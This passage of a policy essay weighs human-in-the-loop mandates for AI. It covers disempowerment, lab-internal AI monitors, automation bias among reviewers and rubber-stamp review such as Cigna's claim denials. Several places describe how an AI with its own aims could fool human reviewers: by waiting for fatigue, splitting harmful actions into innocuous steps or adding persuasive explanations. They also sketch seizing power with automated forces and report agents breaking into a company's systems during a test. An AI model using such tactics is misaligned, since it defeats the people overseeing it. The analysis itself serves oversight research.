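Governments similarly need citizens for taxes, administration and military service. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this need pushed states to build schools and extend political rights. South Korea and Taiwan became democracies partly because their autocratic governments had needed an educated population. "Rentier states", which are funded largely by oil or similar income, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies could end up in the same position.

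The process is hard to reverse because losses in one area cause losses in another. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can use the money to lobby for laws that let them replace more. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) places the danger at the point where people depend on AI systems and no longer have practical ways to contest or replace them.

The history supports a weaker claim than the argument needs. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, so a government can keep serving people even when it depends on them less. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil. If good institutions can outlast the dependence that helped create them, that is a reason to strengthen them before AI takes over people's work.

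*Keep humans in the loop*, an essay by Elliot McKernon and Justin Shovelain for the research group Convergence Analysis, gives a different reason to keep people in their roles. It uses "loop" to mean any social system, such as a supply chain or an army. McKernon and Shovelain claim that people inside these systems limit the damage from harmful competition because they care about the people they deal with. For example, when workers object to something dangerous, managers have to respond. McKernon and Shovelain would therefore automate solitary tasks such as data entry first, and roles that connect many people last. They would choose remote-controlled drones over fully autonomous ones, even if they disliked both.

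Their evidence is thin. Their own example of harmful competition is countries cutting taxes to attract business from each other, and people run all those governments. Empathy evidently doesn't prevent every race to the bottom, though it may prevent some of the worst.

A mandate may not last, and it may require people's involvement without giving them much influence. Kulveit and colleagues include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions among their proposals, but expect such limits to be "mostly" stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a future in which politicians still formally make the decisions, but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

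A legal requirement gives people one kind of leverage. If no insurance claim can be settled without a clerk's signature, the clerks can strike, even if AI does all the thinking. But this leverage lasts only as long as the government wants to keep the law. Kulveit and colleagues warn about this kind of dependence when they discuss redistribution, arguing that using the state to protect people from the economy makes them more reliant on the state just as the state is starting to need them less.

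The best reply is that these limits can be worth having even as a stopgap. Kulveit and colleagues think they may be important steps toward something more durable, and people are better able to build that while they still have influence.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises another objection, that stories of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress, when in reality society obstructs it. This is a fair criticism of the forecast but a much weaker reason not to campaign, because campaigning for mandates is one of the ways society obstructs that progress.

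### People who can refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that officials and soldiers who can refuse orders are a check on anyone who tries to seize power with AI. Someone who wants to overthrow a government, or to stay in office after losing an election, normally needs the cooperation of many people. If AI systems can do the work of the army, the police and the civil service, a handful of people may be enough. A law that keeps humans in those posts would preserve their ability to refuse orders.

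Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which human security forces restrain a government. If it treats them or the population they come from too badly, they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and police officers can also refuse particular orders. Even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. Some governments will want to automate these services to escape such restraints, because an AI system that does what its operators want doesn't challenge its superiors out of personal conviction.

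Human soldiers are a check on AI systems as well as on people. Anyone who seizes power with an automated army has to trust the AI to obey. If it turned out to have aims of its own, the soldiers who might have stopped it would already have been replaced.

This argument hardly depends on how well people do their jobs. A soldier who identifies targets less accurately than a machine can still refuse to fire on a crowd. So evidence that human reviewers miss a system's errors weakens this argument less than it weakens much of the case for mandates.

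A person who is ready to break the constitution won't obey a human-in-the-loop law, and can fill the required posts with loyal followers. The law has to take effect earlier, by determining what forces a country builds. If its weapons can't operate without many people in different places, a would-be dictator has to rebuild them first, which takes time and is hard to hide. But if a human only has to press "approve" in a piece of software, a programmer could remove that step in an afternoon. The protection therefore depends on both how many people the weapons require and how they are engineered. The governments most likely to abuse an automated army are also the least likely to pass such a law, so the argument mostly applies to countries that are still democratic and want to stay that way.

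### Allies

AI safety advocates are a small movement, and few of them can threaten a legislator's seat. But they share the aim of human control with much larger organizations, such as the unions and religious groups that signed the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* and the labor federation behind California's sign-off law. If advocates campaign for human control, they can draw on some of these organizations' political influence.

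Unions can also help keep a mandate in place, because the people whose work it requires have a lasting reason to defend it, even after the public loses interest. An AI safety rule without such a group behind it is easier to repeal quietly.

These allies want human control for different reasons, so a legislator can satisfy the unions with a workplace rule and leave the most advanced AI unregulated. Advocates can reply that allies need to agree on a bill, not on the reasons for it, and that one bill can contain a clause for each of them. Coalitions ordinarily work this way, but the smaller partner needs something to offer the others. The declaration shows that these groups will sign the same principles, but not that a union would reject a good workplace law because it no longer included the clause on frontier AI.

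Campaigning could also lose the movement allies. One objection that Grace takes from the blogger Scott Alexander is that agitating for slower AI betrays sympathetic people inside AI companies, whose goodwill helps to get safety taken seriously there. That worry looks weaker now than it did in 2022. By September 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. They asked the US government to support an international effort to find technical and political ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. People who ask for this are unlikely to feel betrayed by a campaign for human authority over the same process, even though their request isn't for human-in-the-loop mandates.

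### Decisions that nobody outside can see

All four arguments start from public demand, which is mostly about decisions people can see, such as a medical diagnosis or a dismissal from work. But much of the delegation that worries AI safety advocates happens inside AI companies, where AI systems increasingly build their successors.

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which acknowledges that the world can't currently see what happens inside frontier AI companies. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that a person gives high-level instructions and supervises while the AI does most of the work. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but it at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

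According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded how automated they were.

The company is not an ideal source because it used its own product to grade that product, and the exact figure could easily be off by several points. But a steady bias in the grader would have inflated February's number too, so only an odd bias could produce a rise this large in six months. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report published by KSL, puts the starting point at 1% in March, which makes the rise slightly faster. The figure also covers only one company.

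The same data show how human supervision works at this scale. About 30,000 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. An automated monitor screened each action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000. A second monitor examined finished work. According to IT之家, this monitor flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and roughly the 50 most urgent, or one in 2,000 of those flagged, went to a human.

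A law requiring human sign-off on each of these decisions would be unworkable. At ten seconds each, a billion approvals a month would keep more than 17,000 people busy full-time, and ten seconds isn't long enough to understand a change to a model's training code. Kulveit and colleagues warned that AI labor may be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely.

A right to human review doesn't help much either, because someone has to know about a decision and ask for a person to look at it. When an agent changes the data that will train the next model, nobody is notified. The change might eventually harm everyone, but no one has an individual case to submit for review.

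Outside inspectors see more than the public does, but they can't always share it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. The company wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. A safety advocate might accept that reason, but voters still have to take the conclusions on trust.

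Large majorities tell pollsters that they want an off switch for the most powerful AI systems. But voters can punish a politician for a weak law only if they find out that it is weak, and they will hear about a bad decision to fire someone long before they hear about a bad training run. Accidents can bring the dangers of advanced AI to public attention, and a campaign can prepare for them even though it can't control when they happen. According to the Korean forum post, a group of AI agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability, and Anthropic's chief executive cited the incident in calling for slower development.

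### What each argument can still support

The argument from delay is weakened most, because a rule about dismissals slows dismissals and affects frontier research only by reducing developers' revenue, probably by a small amount. To buy useful time, a law has to apply to development itself, so the argument supports very little beyond requiring human authority over the creation of advanced AI. Such a law could cover a few large steps, such as starting a major training run or letting an AI system lead the design of its successor. These decisions are rare, so people could spend weeks reviewing each one, which would delay development. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve themselves with each generation. A statute would have to specify who oversees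 it and what they can stop.

The argument for keeping people necessary holds up better, because much of the loss it describes would occur in ordinary workplaces and public offices. It supports sign-off rules where the person really contributes to the decision. It also supports a right to a human and a duty to build systems that people can oversee, since both help people contest or replace a system before they depend on it completely. But these laws would not affect the research that produces ever better substitutes for people. McKernon and Shovelain consider AI development the most important loop to keep people in, because automation there multiplies automation everywhere else. If they are right, a country could protect its clerks and caseworkers for years while the pressure to replace them kept growing.

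Public demand is well suited to preserving people's ability to refuse government orders to use force. Voters don't need to see each decision to understand why a person should be able to refuse to launch a missile or fire on a demonstration, and the law only has to work on the rare occasions when someone gives such an order. This supports banning the delegation of force to AI and requiring approval from several people who don't all answer to the same superior. The argument also applies to AI companies. An executive who wanted a model with a hidden loyalty would today need the help, or at least the silence, of a number of researchers, but would need fewer as AI takes over more of their work. This is a reason to require several people, some from outside the company, to approve major steps in development. Ordinary voters couldn't tell whether a company was complying, so employees and inspectors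 would have to check for them.

The laws most likely to attract allies are the ones that do least about frontier AI. Unions have good reasons to fight for human sign-off on dismissals, and patients' groups for a right to a human doctor, but neither has a comparable reason to campaign for human approval of training runs. AI safety advocates who join such a campaign should try to get a clause on the development of advanced AI into the same bill, because a union that already has its workplace law has much less reason to help pass a separate one on AI development.

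## Can a human reviewer catch a capable system's errors?

Most human-in-the-loop mandates are based on the assumption that a competent person who reviews a system's proposals will stop more bad decisions than good ones. That requires skill at spotting the system's mistakes, which a soldier doesn't need in order to refuse to fire on a crowd. In some experiments, reviewers have made an accurate system more accurate, but in one recent test they approved about six out of every seven dangerous commands.

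### The case against the reviewer

Green (2022) makes the best-known argument that people can't provide the oversight these laws require, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". The documents rarely cite evidence that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests they can't do so reliably.

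The seven documents that require "meaningful" input set the most demanding standard for reviewers, who must be free to disagree with the algorithm. But US judges already have that freedom when they use scores that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. They often overrule the algorithm to detain people whose scores favor release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. London police officers could reject the matches proposed by a live facial recognition system, but they judged matches to be correct three times as often as the matches actually were.

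Reviewers are also supposed to understand the algorithm and weigh all the relevant information themselves. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, even when the explanations were unrelated to how the algorithm worked. Automation bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify the machine's output.

An agency may adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than the agency's staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Green thinks checking predictions is harder than the staff's original job, because judging a prediction's quality is more difficult than making one.

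Reviewers can catch errors more easily in some tasks than in others. A judge can check a forecast that someone will commit a crime only by making another forecast, which may well be worse. But a lawyer can look up a case that an AI system cites, and a programmer can run the code it wrote. Much of Green's evidence on government comes from forecasts, which are the hardest to check. An override isn't always a mistake, since a judge who detains someone against the algorithm's advice may care about something the algorithm doesn't measure, although this hardly excuses the racial gap. Green mentions one exception, an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Green also says it is an open question how much oversight could improve with better design.

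In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so most used much weaker AI than today's. But AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, and the combination tended to do worse when the AI was ahead.

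### What happens when the AI is wrong

Automation bias is easiest to measure when researchers know the right answer. In a randomized experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals read the same 200 knee MRI scans twice, two weeks apart, looking for a torn ligament. In one round they saw an AI system's diagnosis and confidence level, and in the other they worked alone. The AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. With its help, they made 290 mistakes in 8,000 readings. In 132 of these (45.5%), the clinician was right when working alone but wrong after seeing the AI's wrong diagnosis.

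The 45.5% is a large share of a small number of mistakes. The researchers' breakdown of the readings implies that the AI alone was right about 91% of the time, so clinicians who saw its answers did better than either the AI or the clinicians alone. When the AI was wrong, they still gave the right answer in about 67% of readings, compared with about 77% when they read the same scans without it. Automation bias therefore lowered their accuracy on those scans by about ten percentage points, but they rejected most of the bad advice.

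The 45.5% probably overstates the AI's influence too, because people who read a hard scan twice sometimes change their minds for no particular reason. On the scans the AI got wrong, clinicians switched from wrong to right about half as often as from right to wrong.

The clinicians' lack of awareness is more worrying. The researchers had warned them that the AI was unreliable when its confidence was low, but it still led them into mistakes on those scans. When the researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, all of them denied that the AI had misled them.

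*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested mammogram ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

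Explanations don't necessarily help. In an experiment described in the Radiological Society of North America's *AI influences diagnostic decisions*, doctors who received "local" explanations, which point to the part of an image behind the AI's advice, were 92.8% accurate when the advice was right and 23.6% accurate when it was wrong. They tended to trust the AI more quickly in both cases. People also defer more when advice is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. If that holds outside medicine, reviewers will be worst at catching errors where AI does work that few people can follow.

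Doctors can also go wrong by ignoring good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could consult a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) concluded that too little trust did more damage than too much.

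*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients. Researchers compared the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot with the notes of other doctors, and could barely tell them apart. They take this as evidence against automation bias, in which doctors would simply copy the chatbot, but the notes would look the same if the doctors had ignored it.

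### When review pays

Both kinds of mistake matter, and simple arithmetic shows how they trade off. Suppose that a system is right with probability *a*. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct outputs. The reviewer then fixes (1 − *a*)*c* of all decisions and spoils *af* of them, so review changes accuracy by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *af*.

A reviewer can make a system less accurate even if they are 15 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time, and its reviewer corrects 30% of its errors but overrides 2% of its correct outputs. In 1,000 decisions, the system makes 50 errors, and the reviewer corrects 15 of them. But the reviewer also overrides 19 of the 950 correct decisions, so accuracy falls by 0.4 percentage points, to 94.6%.

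Suppose a system is right with probability *a*, and a reviewer corrects a fraction *c* of its errors but wrongly changes a fraction *f* of its correct answers. Review raises accuracy only if *c*/*f* exceeds *a*/(1 − *a*). The required ratio is 9 for a system that is right 90% of the time, 19 at 95%, 99 at 99%, and 999 at 99.9%. A reviewer who improves this year's system can therefore make a more accurate system worse next year, even if they are just as careful.

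The experiments allow rough estimates of both shares. Another estimate comes from *EduPanel* (2026), in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The last column of the table shows how accurate a system could be before review of that quality stopped helping.

| Task | Errors corrected (*c*) | Correct outputs overridden (*f*) | Review helps if the system is right less than |
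|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 67% | 0.7% | 99% of the time |
| Teaching videos | 44% | 10% | 81% |
| Images with local explanations | 24% | 7% | 77% |
| Mammograms, very experienced readers | 46% | 18% | 72% |
| Mammograms, inexperienced readers | 20% | 20% | 49% |

The row for teaching videos is too generous because it counts an expert's disagreement with the AI as a correction, even though the experts rarely revised their own ratings. The limits also assume that people would review a better system the same way, which they probably wouldn't.

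The knee clinicians did best mainly because they almost never rejected a correct diagnosis. This may be partly because a ligament is usually either torn or not, whereas a mammogram is rated on a scale, and two careful radiologists can easily differ by one step. It helps if a law applies to decisions whose answers a reviewer can check, but many of the decisions people most want a human to make, such as parole, aren't like that.

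### Errors that cost more than others

The formula counts every error equally, so it can't show whether review is worthwhile. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Its goals, in their account, are to catch the system's errors, to take over when it fails, and, most demanding of the three, to do better than either the human or the AI would alone.

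Suppose each error the reviewer corrects would have done harm *L*, and each needless override of a correct output does harm *k*. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, review is worthwhile if (1 − *a*)*cL* is greater than *afk*. In the example with 95% accuracy, each of the 15 errors would have to do about 27% more harm than each of the 19 needless overrides. With the same reviewer and a system that is right 99.9% of the time, an error would have to do about 67 times as much harm as a needless override. An error that destroys a company's records would easily meet that threshold if a needless override causes only a short delay.

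The calculation can also include the reviewer's time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which an AI reviewer checked financial statements. Each lookup took 3 minutes, and each missed error meant 10 hours lost. A full check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it saved time overall only if more than 4.5% of the statements contained an error. If a missed error meant a thousand hours lost instead, a full check would save time at any error rate above 0.045%.

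This is the best argument for having a fallible human review a very accurate system, and it applies to the kind of harm that AI safety advocates worry about. But it requires the reviewer to catch catastrophic errors in particular. There is some reason for hope, since the experts in *EduPanel* caught 29% of errors that were off by two points on the rating scale and 55% of those off by four. However, mistakes that look small can also have severe consequences. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people who checked an AI agent's work from a log of its steps missed small errors that had a big effect on the result.

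The reviewer's catch rate may also fall if the system misleads the reviewer. In these experiments, the errors were either honest mistakes or planted by researchers. An AI system with aims of its own could wait until the reviewer was tired, split a harmful action into harmless-looking steps, or attach a persuasive explanation. Persuading the reviewer may not be hard if explanations unrelated to how an algorithm works can increase people's trust in it. In the example with 99.9% accuracy, if deception cut the catch rate from 30% to 1%, a catastrophic error would have to be about 2,000 times as harmful as a needless override for review to do more good than harm. Some catastrophes would be that harmful, but the reviewer would stop only one in a hundred of them.

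### Doctors against a diagnostic system

In October 2026, *Science* published a study of a Microsoft system that diagnoses patients step by step. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that the system's several AI "doctors" propose, debate and check diagnoses before settling on one. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time. Physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without them. On emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

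Microsoft compared the doctors with the AI but didn't ask them to check its diagnoses, so the study doesn't measure how good they would be as reviewers. A system that is right 83% of the time needs a reviewer whose *c*/*f* is at least 4.9. To correct an error, a doctor has to notice that the AI's diagnosis is wrong and then find the right one. If doctors could do this for 36% of the AI's errors, the same as the share of cases they solved alone, review would help only if they wrongly overrode fewer than about 7% of the AI's correct diagnoses. The 36% is probably optimistic, because the cases the AI gets wrong are likely to be hard for doctors too.

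This applies to the doctors in the study, who were generalists. In a hospital, specialists or teams would normally handle such cases, as 박 notes. The cases were also simulated, and the results do not show whether patients would fare better (EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) mentions a planned hospital study). But the gap is large enough to challenge the assumption that having a doctor approve the diagnosis is always safer. The American College of Physicians holds that AI should not displace physicians' judgment. A summary of a *JAMA* article, epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), raises the possibility that physicians' supervision sometimes makes AI less accurate.

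### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

AI coding agents provide a more direct test of sign-off, since many have had to ask permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's Claude Code did this by default until August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

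Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To measure how often people approve dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

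Only 143 of the human reviewers, or 13.6%, rejected the dangerous command. Reviewers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, itself an AI model, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The overlap between the two matters more for a mandate, because a reviewer who catches the same errors as a machine adds very little. The automated check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers rejected only six of them, about 5%. If Anthropic had required both the automated check and human approval, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

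Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it wants customers to let its agents work longer without interruption. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) similarly criticizes the field because most oversight experiments use artificial tasks.

Evidence from real use is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Many users had also stopped reviewing much of the agent's work. About half had written rules that let some commands run without approval,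 and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

When the agent showed people a plan for a whole task instead of a single command, they rejected 39% of the plans. Some of those rejections must reflect taste or a change of mind, so 39% isn't the rate at which they caught errors. But it does show that the same people who click through hundreds of small requests will stop and object to a large one.

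### Training, planted errors and better tools

Defenders of human review can reply that most of these reviewers had poor working conditions. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) say that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions (including the ability to stay attentive), and the intention to do the job properly. Anthropic's testers had the power to reject a command, but after 50 requests they had little attention left. Sterz and colleagues also cite studies in which operators caught automated systems' errors, and describe the research overall as mixed.

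Training is the most obvious remedy and has the least support. The knee clinicians saw examples of the AI's mistakes beforehand and still accepted new ones. Green accepts that training can reduce automation bias but not that it can eliminate it. Requiring reviewers to make a preliminary decision before they see the AI's answer may work better, because they can't simply adopt it. Green considers this promising. However, reviewers then do the whole job themselves, which uses up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

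Planted errors, like the ones in Anthropic's test, measure how well a reviewer catches mistakes, so nobody has to assume it. An employer or inspector can slip known mistakes into ordinary work and count how many the reviewer corrects. The test must also score how the reviewer handles correct outputs, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. Regular tests might keep reviewers alert, because reviewers would see more errors than the system makes on its own.

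Planting errors is a good test of reviewers only if the errors resemble real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked AI systems to find them. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of adding a mistake. A test with only inserted mistakes would have hidden this weakness. Testing for deception is harder, and would probably require specialists to design harmful actions that look harmless. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, has done this for Anthropic's automated check by injecting attacks into coding sessions. Companies could test human reviewers in the same way.

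Better tools help most when they give the reviewer something to check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an AI assistant for people who review debt cases in which the person sued never responded. It cites the documents behind its answers, and reviewers who used it made 47% to 62% fewer errors on three of the legal requirements and worked faster. They were checking creditors' paperwork rather than an AI system's decisions, but much of the task is similar.

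Tools can also make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes an interface that listed what a task required and what the agent had assumed. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. A company that judged such a tool by its users' opinions would think it had improved oversight.

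Another approach is to hide the AI's answer when it is likely to mislead. In a simulation based on the knee experiment, withholding the diagnosis on 16 of the 200 scans prevented 41.7% of the cases in which the AI had turned a right answer into a wrong one, and lost only 3.2% of the cases in which the AI had corrected the clinician. Total mistakes fell by only 8.6%. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that withholding poor predictions can improve the joint performance of people and AI. Hiding answers works only if the person can do the task alone, which becomes less likely as AI takes on harder work.

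Reviewers can also focus on cases where the system is unsure. How much work this saves depends on how well the system's confidence predicts whether it is right. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human review differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. But a system that is confidently wrong, or that hides its uncertainty, won't flag its worst errors for review.

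These remedies make human review more plausible for decisions that are few in number, have serious consequences if wrong, and can be checked. Anthropic has replaced most approvals in its coding agent with an automated check, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. None of the experiments covers a decision like whether to begin a major training run, where reviewers could take weeks and question the developers. Before relying on such reviewers' approval, a regulator could test them by hiding known flaws in the safety documents they read.

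## When does a required human review become a formality?

A reviewer who could catch a system's errors won't catch many if they have one second for each case, or if their employer only needs their name on a form. The result is oversight theater, in which a person formally reviews decisions but has little effect on what the system does. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a law can be worded so that a company benefits from adding a person who does nothing, and the company usually saves money by keeping the review short.

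### A person as an exemption

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies only to significant decisions made "solely" by automated means. A company may make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, safeguards are required, normally including the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result. A company can escape these requirements by adding an employee to the decision, and the cheapest employee to add is one who agrees quickly. SmarterArticles cites Ben Wagner's 2019 term for this, "quasi-automation".

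Regulators saw early that human review could be faked. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes EU guidelines under which an organization cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". The EU court's SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 dealt with a subtler case, in which a credit agency argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. The court rejected this argument, which would have left an applicant who was turned down for a loan with nobody to question, because the lender could say that its staff had decided and didn't know how the score worked. But the ruling covers a score only if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender can still argue about how strongly it relied on the score, and outsiders can't easily check.

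The UK has instead reduced the incentive to use a pretend reviewer. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, since February 5, 2026, organizations may generally make solely automated decisions as long as they provide safeguards and a right to challenge the outcome. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, remain more restricted. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* lists the rights in the new Article 22C, which let people make their case, ask for a human to intervene, and contest the decision. A company that admits to automating a decision now takes on some duties, whereas before it would usually have been breaking the law.

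Some companies may not realize that their human review is a formality. On March 31, 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reported on more than 30 employers that use automated recruitment tools, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Most of them thought their tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence suggested that the tools were making the decisions, according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*. In its case study, a system marks job applicants green, amber or red. The hiring manager has been trained to review every score, but reads the green applications carefully and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicks to reject each applicant.

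Such an employer gives rejected applicants neither a real review nor the safeguards the law requires in its place. The employers in the ICO's study had volunteered to take part, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026), so the practice may well be more common among employers that didn't volunteer.

The British approach also depends on what counts as "meaningful" involvement, and Computer Weekly reported that the bill let ministers decide this by regulation. A government that wanted more automation could lower the standard without passing another law.

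New York City's hiring law has a similar loophole, although it requires audits rather than human review. Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for race and gender bias every year, to post the results, and to tell applicants about the tool. But it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. As *Null Compliance* (2024) points out, the law could cover one employer but not another that uses the same model, depending on how much influence each gives the score.

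For that study, 155 student investigators looked at 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools, may have emailed their notices, or may have decided that their managers' judgment counted for more than the score. Nobody outside a company could tell which explanation applied, a condition the study names in its title. Employers also had a financial reason to stay silent. Fines for a violation were capped at $547,500 a year, while an audit that revealed bias could lead to a much more expensive discrimination case.

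Lawmakers elsewhere in the US have tried many other wordings. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* finds bills that forbid businesses from "solely relying" on AI, make a human the "final" decision-maker, or require "oversight", "review" or "meaningful review". Making a human the final decision-maker doesn't help much by itself, since the ICO's hiring manager had that role.

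AI safety advocates would run into the same problem if they asked for limits on "fully autonomous" AI research. Claude led about a quarter of the research that Anthropic measured in August 2026, but a law worded that way would have covered none of it because people were still supervising it.

### A second per decision

In March 2023, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reported that the US health insurer Cigna used a program to check certain claims against a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for each diagnosis. Company doctors then rejected the mismatches in batches, without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

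That totals about 100 hours of work. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full-time for two months. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer can reject it on medical grounds, so Cigna needed doctors to sign, but it had no commercial reason to pay them for longer reviews.

The same incentive exists wherever a company buys a system to save labor, because every minute of real review reduces that saving. An insurer's incentive is stronger, since a careful doctor might approve claims that the program would have denied. The company also sets the pace of review, so a conscientious reviewer may have to choose between reading the files and keeping up.

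Cigna said the process sped up payment for routine claims, and that it denied nobody care because the patients had already been treated. It has a point about routine claims, since a doctor may have little to add when a claim fails because two codes don't match. But then it would be more honest to let the program reject the claim and tell the patient that it did. A patient who thinks a doctor has studied their file has less reason to appeal, and in one internal document Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

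In response, a committee of the US House of Representatives demanded documents from Cigna in May 2023, and patients filed a class action in federal court in California that July. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of the claims and let others go ahead.

Since January 2025, California has allowed only a physician or another qualified professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, and the reviewer must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances. Arizona's law, which took effect in the summer of 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and not to rely "solely" on anyone else's recommendation. Both laws describe the reviewer's task much better than a bare signature requirement would. But neither limits how many denials a reviewer may sign in an hour, and an investigator would need the insurer's own records to find out how many were signed.

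### Someone to blame

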